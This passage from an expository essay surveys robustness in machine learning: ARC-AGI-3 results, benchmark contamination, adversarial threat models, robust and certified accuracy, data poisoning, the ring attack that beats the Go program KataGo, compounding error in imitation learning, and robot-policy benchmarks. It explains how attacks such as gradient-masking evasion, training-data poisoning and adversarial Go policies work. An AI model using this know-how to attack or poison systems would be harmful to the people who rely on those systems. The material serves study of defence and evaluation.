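| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier official setup discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder explains, and the foundation replied that it used no provider-specific settings so that comparisons would be fair. The standard setup is better for ranking models, but the provider adapter seems more relevant for judging whether a system can adapt, because a system that discards its reasoning about a new environment has to repeat it, and nobody would choose to deploy it that way.

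People are no longer more efficient than the best models either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency.

These are strong results on two steps in open-world learning, working out unfamiliar rules and acting on them, but they don't cover detecting that something has changed. A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows that every game is new, whereas a SAIL-ON agent has settled into a routine when the world changes without warning. A model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still spend a long time applying old rules in a SAIL-ON test. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, as the foundation points out, so a player can trust a rule after seeing it work once. One observation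 is less reliable in a hospital, where a treatment that fails once may have failed by chance.

### Novel to a model with undisclosed training data

Whether a game is a world novelty to a model depends on the model's training data, and for most leading models only the developer knows what that data contains. Outsiders can sometimes show from a single sign that something is not new to a model. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version of ARC, the model's reasoning used ARC's own mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

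Showing that something is new is much harder. Keeping the games secret rules out memorised solutions, but a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those, so that the hidden games are no longer a new kind of problem for the model. The foundation believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. For the third, it tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike one another. It considers two games too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game takes 100 lines to solve, the games are too similar if a joint program needs 100 lines or fewer. This is a sensible way to compare games within the collection, but nobody outside the company that developed a model can run the same check against its training data.

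A tester can establish the weaker claim that a model learned something during the test. Suppose the tester shuffles the functions of five keys just before a game starts. There are 120 possible arrangements, and the model can't have learned from its training data which one the tester picked, so a model that plays well must have discovered it during the game. This doesn't prove that shuffled keys were a new kind of problem for the model, and a model with plenty of practice at them would do better than one without.

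The same limit applies to the ARC-AGI-3 scores. They are good evidence that the best models can discover the rules of a game they haven't played, but weaker evidence of how they handle changes unlike anything in their training. A model's developer could search its training data for similar games, but the testers would first have to give it the hidden games, and could not reuse them as a hidden test.

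## Adversarial action

The man who altered a few pixels of a healthy chest X-ray for an insurance claim meant to fool the hospitals' classifier, whereas nobody designed the new lung disease to do so. His intent changes what testers have to look for. An input that turns up by chance once in a billion times hardly matters under the other four conditions, but an adversary who finds it can submit it every day.

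### Threat models

*Robust to attack* has no definite meaning without a threat model, which specifies what an adversary knows, wants and is allowed to change. For example, if an adversary may replace a healthy patient's X-ray with one from a patient who has pneumonia, any good classifier will output the label "pneumonia".

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A black-box attacker has only a general idea of how the system works, a gray-box attacker can also submit inputs and see the outputs, and a white-box attacker has the model's weights and code. The essay advises against relying on secrecy, because researchers have carried out many black-box attacks. A targeted attack, which must produce a particular label, is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds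 with any wrong label.

An adversary may change the inputs at the time of use, or change the training data, which researchers call data poisoning. An adversary can also act in the same environment as a policy. An opponent in a board game cannot edit what a game-playing program sees, but can choose moves that lead to positions the program handles badly. (Strategic classification overlaps with the first kind.)

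Researchers usually limit how much an attacker can change an image. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, the attacker can change one value by half its range, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but can't change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by eight steps, because that change has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.7. A model can therefore withstand attacks within one limit but not the other.

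### Robust error and adversarial training

Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, defines robust error for any set of permitted changes. Let $\mathcal{U}(x)$ be all the versions of input $x$ that the adversary may submit, normally including $x$ itself. In the notation used for expected loss, robust error is

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x)} \ell(f(z), y)\Big].$$

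The maximum is inside the expectation because the attacker sees each input and picks the most damaging change for it. With the 0-or-1 loss, an input counts as an error if at least one permitted version of it gets a wrong label. Suppose a classifier labels 92 of 100 images correctly, but 30 of those 92 each have a permitted change that would make the classifier mislabel them. Its ordinary error is 8% and its robust error is 38%.

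Adversarial training minimizes the same quantity on the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x_i)} \ell(f(z), y_i).$$

Developers can't try every permitted change to an image, so they alternate between two approximate steps. They search for a damaging change to each training image, then adjust the classifier to lower its loss on the changed images.

Training a classifier to withstand adversarial inputs can fail even when ordinary training would work. Montasser proves that for some families of classifiers, no method that picks a single member of the family reliably achieves low robust error on new inputs, but a majority vote among several members, trained on carefully chosen subsets of the data, can do so. The proof concerns the worst case, so it is unclear how much it matters for the networks people use.

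### Why random changes are a poor test

In a hypothetical example, a linear classifier multiplies each of 10,000 input values by a weight, adds the results and returns "pneumonia" if the total is positive. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. One healthy X-ray has a total of −1, and an attacker may change each input value by up to 0.02.

The worst change raises every value with a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers every value with a negative weight by 0.02. Each of these 10,000 adjustments adds 0.0002 to the score, for a total of 2.0. The score becomes +1, and the classifier now returns "pneumonia".

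If a tester instead picks the direction of each change at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0002 = 0.02$, a hundredth of the worst case. Flipping the label would require the score to move 50 times that far. The probability of this is below $e^{-1250}$, so even a trillion random changes of this size to every X-ray would almost certainly not flip a label.

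A test that uses random changes can't distinguish a fragile classifier from a sturdier one. Suppose a second classifier has 100 weights of size 0.1 and ignores the other 9,900 values. Random changes again move its score by about 0.02, but the worst change moves it by only 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2. The two classifiers look equally robust on average, although an attacker can move the second one's score only a tenth as far. Adversarial training would favour the second, because the worst change to a linear score is 0.02 times the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 100 for the first classifier and 10 for the second.

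A common explanation for the fragility of neural networks is that they have many inputs and behave roughly like linear classifiers over short distances. In the 2020 ranking by RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended image classifiers, an ordinary network was 94.78% accurate on CIFAR-10, but 0.00% accurate when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

### Accuracy under a standard set of attacks

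RobustBench measures accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of white-box and black-box attacks. *RobustBench*, the benchmark's paper, reports that a large study with AutoAttack had improved on almost all of the robustness evaluations in the original publications by exposing weaknesses that the defences' developers had missed.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that a damaging change exists, but attacks can miss such changes. If 620 of 1,000 test images are still classified correctly under AutoAttack, robust accuracy on those images is at most 62%, and a better attack could lower that bound.

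Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the top RobustBench results as of July 2026:

| Images | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

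The newest models in the ranking date from 2024. The perturbation limit for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the two scores don't show which task is harder to defend.

Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the limit set on perturbation size. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a fairly small network design with adversarial training had an AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at a limit of 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

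Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on defences rarely report what an undefended model would score. Without any attack, the 30 defended ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended models with the same architecture. A buyer who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer an undefended model.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate, a proof that no permitted change can alter the label. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an input without a certificate may still be safe. If 450 of the 1,000 images meet both conditions, robust accuracy on them is between 45% and 62%, with 170 images undecided.

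One method limits how fast the score can change. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use the Lipschitz constant $K$, a number such that a change of length $r$ never moves the score by more than $Kr$. If the sign of the score $f(x)$ decides the label, the label is safe against every change shorter than

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

For the first linear classifier, $K$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 1. Therefore, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below 1 can flip the label of the X-ray with a score of −1. The attack that flipped this label had a length of 2.

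Multiplying the constants of a neural network's layers gives a bound for the whole network, but this bound can be far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if the network as a whole never stretches a distance. The certified radius would then be about a thousand times too small. LipNeXt avoids this problem by using layers that never increase distances, so the product stays at 1. This let Hu and colleagues certify networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million.

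Another method, randomized smoothing, has the classifier label many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two most common labels have probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, the winner stays the same for every change of $\ell_2$ length up to

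$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64. The probabilities are estimates from 10,000 noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance (at most 0.1%) of being wrong.

Noise makes images harder to classify, so Hedayatnia and colleagues first remove it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The cleaned images differ slightly from real ones, which is a distribution shift, so the researchers train the classifier on the most damaging cases of that shift.

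These are some of the best results in the two papers:

| Images | Permitted $\ell_2$ change | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | Lipschitz | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Lipschitz | 41.0% | 22.4% |
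| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% |

Smoothing looks much better on ImageNet, but that result comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is about 9 percentage points. It also uses large pretrained models, and the guarantee requires classifying many noisy copies of every image.

The certified changes are tiny. A change with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.0, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by about two thirds of one brightness step. The $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 in the AutoAttack results allows changes with an $\ell_2$ length about six times as large.

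Certified accuracy also tends to be well below accuracy under attack at the same limit. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, the best accuracy under AutoAttack is 87.28%, while the best certified accuracy in Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison is 63.4%. These results come from different classifiers, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on the same classifier's robust accuracy.

### Success rate and effort

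Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, for which an attack works. It means little unless the report also gives the effort allowed, such as the number of attempts, the hours of expert work or the amount of computing. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 99.3% in 500, which an attacker could make by running a program overnight.

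A plot of attack success against effort proves that an attacker can succeed with a given amount of effort. The curve may level off because the system is secure against further effort, or because this particular attack has reached its limit.

Evaluators of language models count how often attacks make a model produce something its developer meant to prevent. This is the most natural measure for these models because they accept any text, and text has no agreed equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness. When attacks rarely succeed, whoever judges the answers can record more false successes than real ones, just as a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections when out-of-population inputs are rare.

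Findings on language models have been discouraging. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites work from 2022 in which language models remained exploitable after substantial adversarial training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also lists language models among the systems that fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs. Neither finding shows how often attacks succeed against today's models, which have different safeguards and face different attackers.

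### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Many defences have looked strong until someone tried an adaptive attack, or even a better standard one. The 2020 RobustBench ranking includes four defences, published in 2019 and 2020, whose accuracy was about 90% or more on ordinary images but less than 2% under AutoAttack.

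One reason is gradient masking. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Suppose the developers of the linear classifier round its score to the nearest whole number before using it. A tiny change to the X-ray almost never changes the rounded score, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The classifier's measured accuracy under that attack would be very high. But changing each value by 0.02 in the right direction still moves the score from −1 to +1, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can use the unrounded score to find the right direction for each value.

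AutoAttack catches some of these cases because it includes attacks that don't need the gradient. The RobustBench maintainers also restrict which models they accept, and argue that this makes a standard attack accurate enough. Adaptive evaluations take a lot of time, and nobody can standardize them because each has to fit one defence. The maintainers still invite them, partly to keep new defences from becoming too specialized in resisting AutoAttack. Developers who try adaptive attacks on their own defences can still miss weaknesses, as Tramèr and colleagues showed for many defences in 2020.

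*Auto-ART* (2026) automates part of the checking. It flagged 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients, although with so few setups the true detection rate could be below two thirds. The tool also computes a preliminary score, which ranked ten models much as AutoAttack did and ran about 30 times faster. The score could save developers time when choosing which models to examine, but if AutoAttack is the standard for judging it, it will miss the weaknesses that AutoAttack misses.

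*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* divides defences into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has seriously tried to break. In 2023, its authors knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Certificates, which are proofs that a system is robust to specified changes, are a partial exception. An attack can't succeed with a change that a correct proof covers, so the attacker has to use one that it doesn't cover, which is often easy.

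### Are small changes realistic?

Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within an $\ell_\infty$ limit. They can rotate an image, put a sticker on an object or search for a natural photograph that the classifier gets wrong. The insurance claimant who submitted an infant's X-ray didn't change any pixels. On this view, a decade of research has produced defences against a kind of attack that hardly anyone carries out.

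RobustBench's maintainers reply that robustness to small changes is useful for other purposes, including security applications, interpretability and robustness to kinds of change that were absent from training. I think the definition of robust error provides a better reply. If a real attacker can make every small change and others, the maximum is over a larger set, so robust error cannot be lower. A classifier that fails the small-change test will therefore fail against the real attacker too. Small changes are also easy to define exactly, which makes proofs possible.

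This reply justifies the test, but not the claim that a classifier is secure if it passes. Protection against one kind of change may not extend to another, and FAR.AI's essay cites evidence of trade-offs between them. Even among limits on the size of a change, *Auto-ART* reports a worst-case gap between different norms of 23.5 points, averaged over ten models.

Montasser studies a much stronger adversary, who may submit any input. Guarantees are still possible if the classifier receives inputs in batches and may decline to answer some. These conditions would suit an insurer that processes claims overnight better than a car that must brake immediately.

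### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't change the inputs may be able to change the training data, especially if developers collect it from the web. Vepakomma, in *Robustness in train and test time*, describes the usual setup. A share $1-\epsilon$ of the examples is genuine, the adversary chooses the remaining $\epsilon$ freely, and the training algorithm doesn't know which are which. If $A(S')$ is the classifier that algorithm $A$ produces from training set $S'$, the quantity to measure is

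$$\max_{S'} R\big(A(S')\big),$$

the highest expected loss over all training sets the adversary could produce. Adding random label errors to the data does not measure this, for the same reason that random pixel changes do not measure robust error. Looking through the images may not help either. Vepakomma cites a 2018 experiment in which poisoned images looked normal to people but made a classifier confuse a fish with a dog.

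The simplest case is estimating an average. If 99 patients take an average dose of 10 mg and someone adds a false record of 10,000 mg, the mean rises to about 110 mg. An attacker can move the mean by any amount with a single record. The median barely moves, because the false record affects it only through its rank among the doses.

Taking the median of each feature separately does not protect well against poisoning when there are many features. If 1% of the records are poisoned, each median may be off by only about 0.01 standard deviations. But the errors can all point in the attacker's chosen direction, and over 10,000 features they add up to a distance of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$ standard deviation. The Tukey median, which takes into account every direction in the data and not just the individual features, avoids the factor of $\sqrt{10{,}000}$, but computing it exactly is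 infeasible for large problems.

Filtering is a practical alternative. Poisoned records that shift the mean in some direction also increase the variance in that direction. Suppose the genuine data have a variance of 1, and the attacker places 1% of the records 100 units away. The mean moves by 1 unit, but the variance in that direction rises to about 100, which is easy to detect. The algorithm then gives less weight to the records responsible and repeats the check. If the attacker places the records only 3 units away, the variance rises by less than 0.1 and the attack may go undetected, but the mean moves by only 0.03.

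These guarantees rely on assumptions about the genuine data, such as that they follow a bell-shaped distribution. The guarantees also apply only to averages, and a method that protects an average may not protect a neural network, which can learn a special response to a few unusual images with little effect on its overall accuracy.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go avoids the problem of unrealistic changes because its rules determine exactly what an opponent may do. It also seems like a favourable case for defenders, because the best programs play far better than people and learned by playing against an opponent that was trying to win.

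In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring without KataGo detecting the threat. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out.

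Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence. These attackers could query the defended program's network but not see its weights.

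KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and Tseng and colleagues measure this search in visits. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added examples, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added examples, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
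| Added examples, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The original attacker never beat the version of KataGo trained on added examples, so testing with that attacker alone would have made the defence look successful. After retraining, the attacker won up to 92% of games, using 8% as much compute as the defence. Most of the successful strategies were variations on the ring that a person would find no harder to counter than the original.

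The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker's win rate against the nine-round defender fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much, while the original attacker's win rate had no such drop against the undefended program. Long searches therefore give the defender substantial protection against the new attacker, but not against the one trained in the ninth round.

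The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both kinds of network and reduced the attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games, so the attacker could not adapt. The result is encouraging evidence that the combined network recognises rings better, but it is weak evidence of robustness, because retrained attackers had beaten KataGo's defences.

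Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough variety of attacks might still work, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. Finding the attacks takes much more, and in their nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much as the defence. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while attackers probe it, so an attacker could no longer practise against a frozen copy.

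## Learned policies, whose actions shape what they see

A policy's actions affect its later inputs, whereas misreading one X-ray doesn't change which X-ray a classifier gets next. If a driving policy steers slightly too far left, its next camera image comes from a position slightly too far left. If everyone who supplied the training data drove in the middle of the lane, the data contains no such images. A policy can therefore leave its training data through its own mistakes, even though nothing in the world has changed.

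### How errors compound

In imitation learning, developers record an expert and train a policy to choose the expert's action in each recorded situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on how badly this can go. Let $\epsilon$ be the average rate at which the policy $\pi$ departs from the expert $\pi^*$ in situations that the expert encounters, and let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1. The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

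$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the excess cost can be as high as $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$. The total cost of 100 steps is at most 100, so the bound doesn't rule out a policy that fails at every step. A classifier with the same error rate would make one mistake in 100 inputs on average.

In the worst case, a policy always picks the wrong action at the first of 100 steps and would agree with the expert at the other 99. Its error rate on the expert's recordings is 1%, but if it never recovers from the first mistake, it fails at all 100 steps.

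A milder case has the same 1% chance of an error at every step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a policy that never recovers from its first error. If that error comes at step $t$, which has probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, the policy loses $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is about 37 steps out of 100. Over 10 steps, the same policy would lose about 0.5 steps on average, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about 70 times as large.

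Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). Developers train a first policy on the expert's recordings and let it act. The expert then gives the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the developers add these answers to the training set, retrain and repeat. The excess cost is now at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations the policy encounters, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. With $u = 5$ and the same error rate of 0.01, the bound is 5 steps out of 100.

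This helps only if recovery is possible. If a wrong action sends the car off a bridge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the new bound is no better than the old one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert while acting. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews the result that DAgger avoids this growth when the expert can recover from mistakes with limited additional loss.

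Compounding error is still a concern for robots. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls DAgger a standard method for reducing it, and notes that people also cite compounding error to justify letting a policy commit to several actions at a time. A policy that chooses 10 actions at once makes only 10 decisions in a 100-step task. If it had a 1% chance of error per decision and was lost after its first error, it would lose about 5 steps on average, compared with 37 if it decided at every step. But the policy can't react to changes between decisions, and choosing ten actions correctly is presumably harder than choosing one.

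Agreement with recorded experts is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy will perform. Evaluating a policy requires letting it act and observing the situations it reaches.

### Five places where a shift can start

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the changes that a policy can face. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In one step, the world is in state $s$, the policy receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, the world moves to state $s'$, and the policy receives a reward $r$. The joint distribution splits into five factors:

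$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

The first factor matters separately only at the start of an episode, because every later state follows from the previous step. A shift means that at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors has changed. The examples here are for a robot that sorts parcels.

| Source of the shift | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
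| Initial state | $p(s_0)$ | Parcels arrive in a heap instead of a row |
| Observation | $p(o\mid s)$ | Someone knocks the camera sideways |
| Policy implementation | $p(a\mid s,o)$ | Engineers round the network's numbers to fit a cheaper chip |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | Wet parcels slip out of the gripper |
| Reward | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | The company starts to penalize damage more than delay |

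Each change can occur in three regimes. It can come between training and deployment, which Wibowo and colleagues call out-of-distribution generalization, or during interaction, while the policy is still learning, which they call non-stationarity. In the third, it comes at both times, as when a robot trains through changing weather and then moves to a wetter country.

By this definition, an imitation learner that gets lost has not undergone a distribution shift, because its own actions led it somewhere new while the environment stayed the same. Most people would still call this a shift, since the learner's inputs differ from its training data. But the narrower definition helps in choosing a repair. A lost imitation learner needs training data from the places it reaches, whereas a robot with a crooked camera needs its camera straightened.

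Finding the source of a shift from the robot's data can be impossible. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees correctly which side it is on. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but its camera image is mirrored. It still observes "left" 70% of the time, so a monitor that checks only the first observations would find no change, even though both the starting probabilities and the camera image have changed. Once the agent acts, its mirrored movements might reveal the change.

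They also classified the experiments in 11 published studies. Seven studies changed the initial state, seven changed the transition dynamics (three changed both) and one changed the reward. None changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. They chose the studies as illustrations, and the result depends partly on how they define the categories. For example, a repainted background counts as a changed initial state, while a moved camera counts as a changed observation. Of the two gaps, the lack of policy implementation tests seems more worrying, because developers often compress a network before they put it on a robot.

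### A score for adaptation

For policies that keep learning after a change, Wibowo and colleagues propose a shift adaptation score (SAS), which combines average performance, final performance and recovery in a single number. They first convert performance to a scale from 0 to 1. Let $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ be average performance in a window before and after the change, and combine them as

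$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}}).$$

Let $Z_{\text{end}}$ be performance at the end of the later window, $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ the rise from the lowest point to the end, and $T_{\text{rec}}/H_{\text{post}}$ the share of the window that passed before performance returned to a chosen target (1 if it never did). The score is

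$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

Suppose a robot sorts 90% of parcels correctly before a change. Afterwards its accuracy falls to 20%, climbs back to 80%, and averages 50%, never reaching the target of 90%. Then $Z_{\text{final}}$ is 0.63, the numerator is 0.71, the denominator is $1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 1.08$, and the score is 0.66.

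The score has some odd properties. A robot with the same results after the change but only 50% before it would score 0.59, although its average performance didn't fall. If the original robot had never fallen below 40%, with everything else the same, it would have scored 0.64 instead of 0.66, because a shallower fall leaves less to recover. Wibowo and colleagues recommend reporting the components next to the score, and readers should probably look at the components first.

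They tested the score on a 30-by-30 grid, where an agent must reach a target while avoiding ten obstacles and sees only the cells around it. They compared DQN, which some of the Angry Birds agents also used, with A2C and PPO, which adjust action probabilities using recent experience. Training lasted 400 episodes, with one change after episode 250. The table gives mean scores over five runs.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
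|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts on a different side (initial state) | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| View displaced by one cell in each direction (observation) | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Action values or scores rounded (policy implementation) | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Obstacles begin to move (transition dynamics) | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Sizes of rewards and penalties changed (reward) | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

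No method is best in every case. When the obstacles move, DQN has its highest score and PPO has its lowest. Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since results varied widely between runs. The methods also had different success rates just before the change, about 96% for DQN and 73% for PPO. PPO's average success rate rose slightly after its view was displaced, so it was probably still learning the original task, in which case its score reflects both that learning and its adaptation to the change.

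Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect of each change separately, and every value lies between −0.020 and 0.004. These values would be small even if a change did serious harm at first, because the researchers computed them from a success rate averaged over the preceding 50 episodes, and one new episode can move that average by at most 0.02. DQN's fall of 0.020 after the change of starting side is the largest that this measurement could have recorded.

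### Disturbing each part of the loop

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger set of tests, with over 60 simulated tasks in robotics and control. A tester can disturb what the policy observes (including its reward), the action it takes, or the environment. The disturbance can be random noise, an adversary's choice, a change to the robot's body or dynamics, or an outside event such as wind or a second arm that gets in the way.

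The tester also chooses when the disturbance begins. An in-training test applies it during both training and testing, to measure whether a method can learn under those conditions. A post-training test applies it only after training, to measure whether the policy can withstand a disturbance it was not trained on. Gu and colleagues found that performance degraded quickly as noise increased, especially in post-training tests.

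Wibowo and colleagues list the post-training results for PPO on HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body has to run. The noise is Gaussian.

| Noise during the test | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,751 | – |
| On observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| On observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| On actions | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| On actions | 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

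The return is the total reward in an episode. It is safer to treat each result as holding only for the kind and size of noise tested, because a standard deviation of 0.10 may not disturb sensors and motors equally. The results therefore don't establish that policies are more sensitive to bad sensors than to bad motors. The size of a disturbance can matter a great deal. In RL-ViGen, another benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, a method called PIE-G controlled a simulated hand and succeeded in 71% of trials after a mild change of camera view but only 16% after a strong one. Colour changes made less difference, with success rates of 65% under mild changes and 60% under strong ones.

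Gu and colleagues also used a language model as the adversary. It received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the policy to act on. These attacks lowered PPO's performance more than uniform random noise within the same limits, and more frequent attacks lowered it further. As with attacks on classifiers, these results are only upper bounds on worst-case performance.

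### Robot policies that memorised the table

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot arm movements. Developers usually compare them on LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. Many policies now succeed in over 90% of trials. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to see.

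Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time and measured success rates before and after. Three of their ten policies are typical:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
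| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

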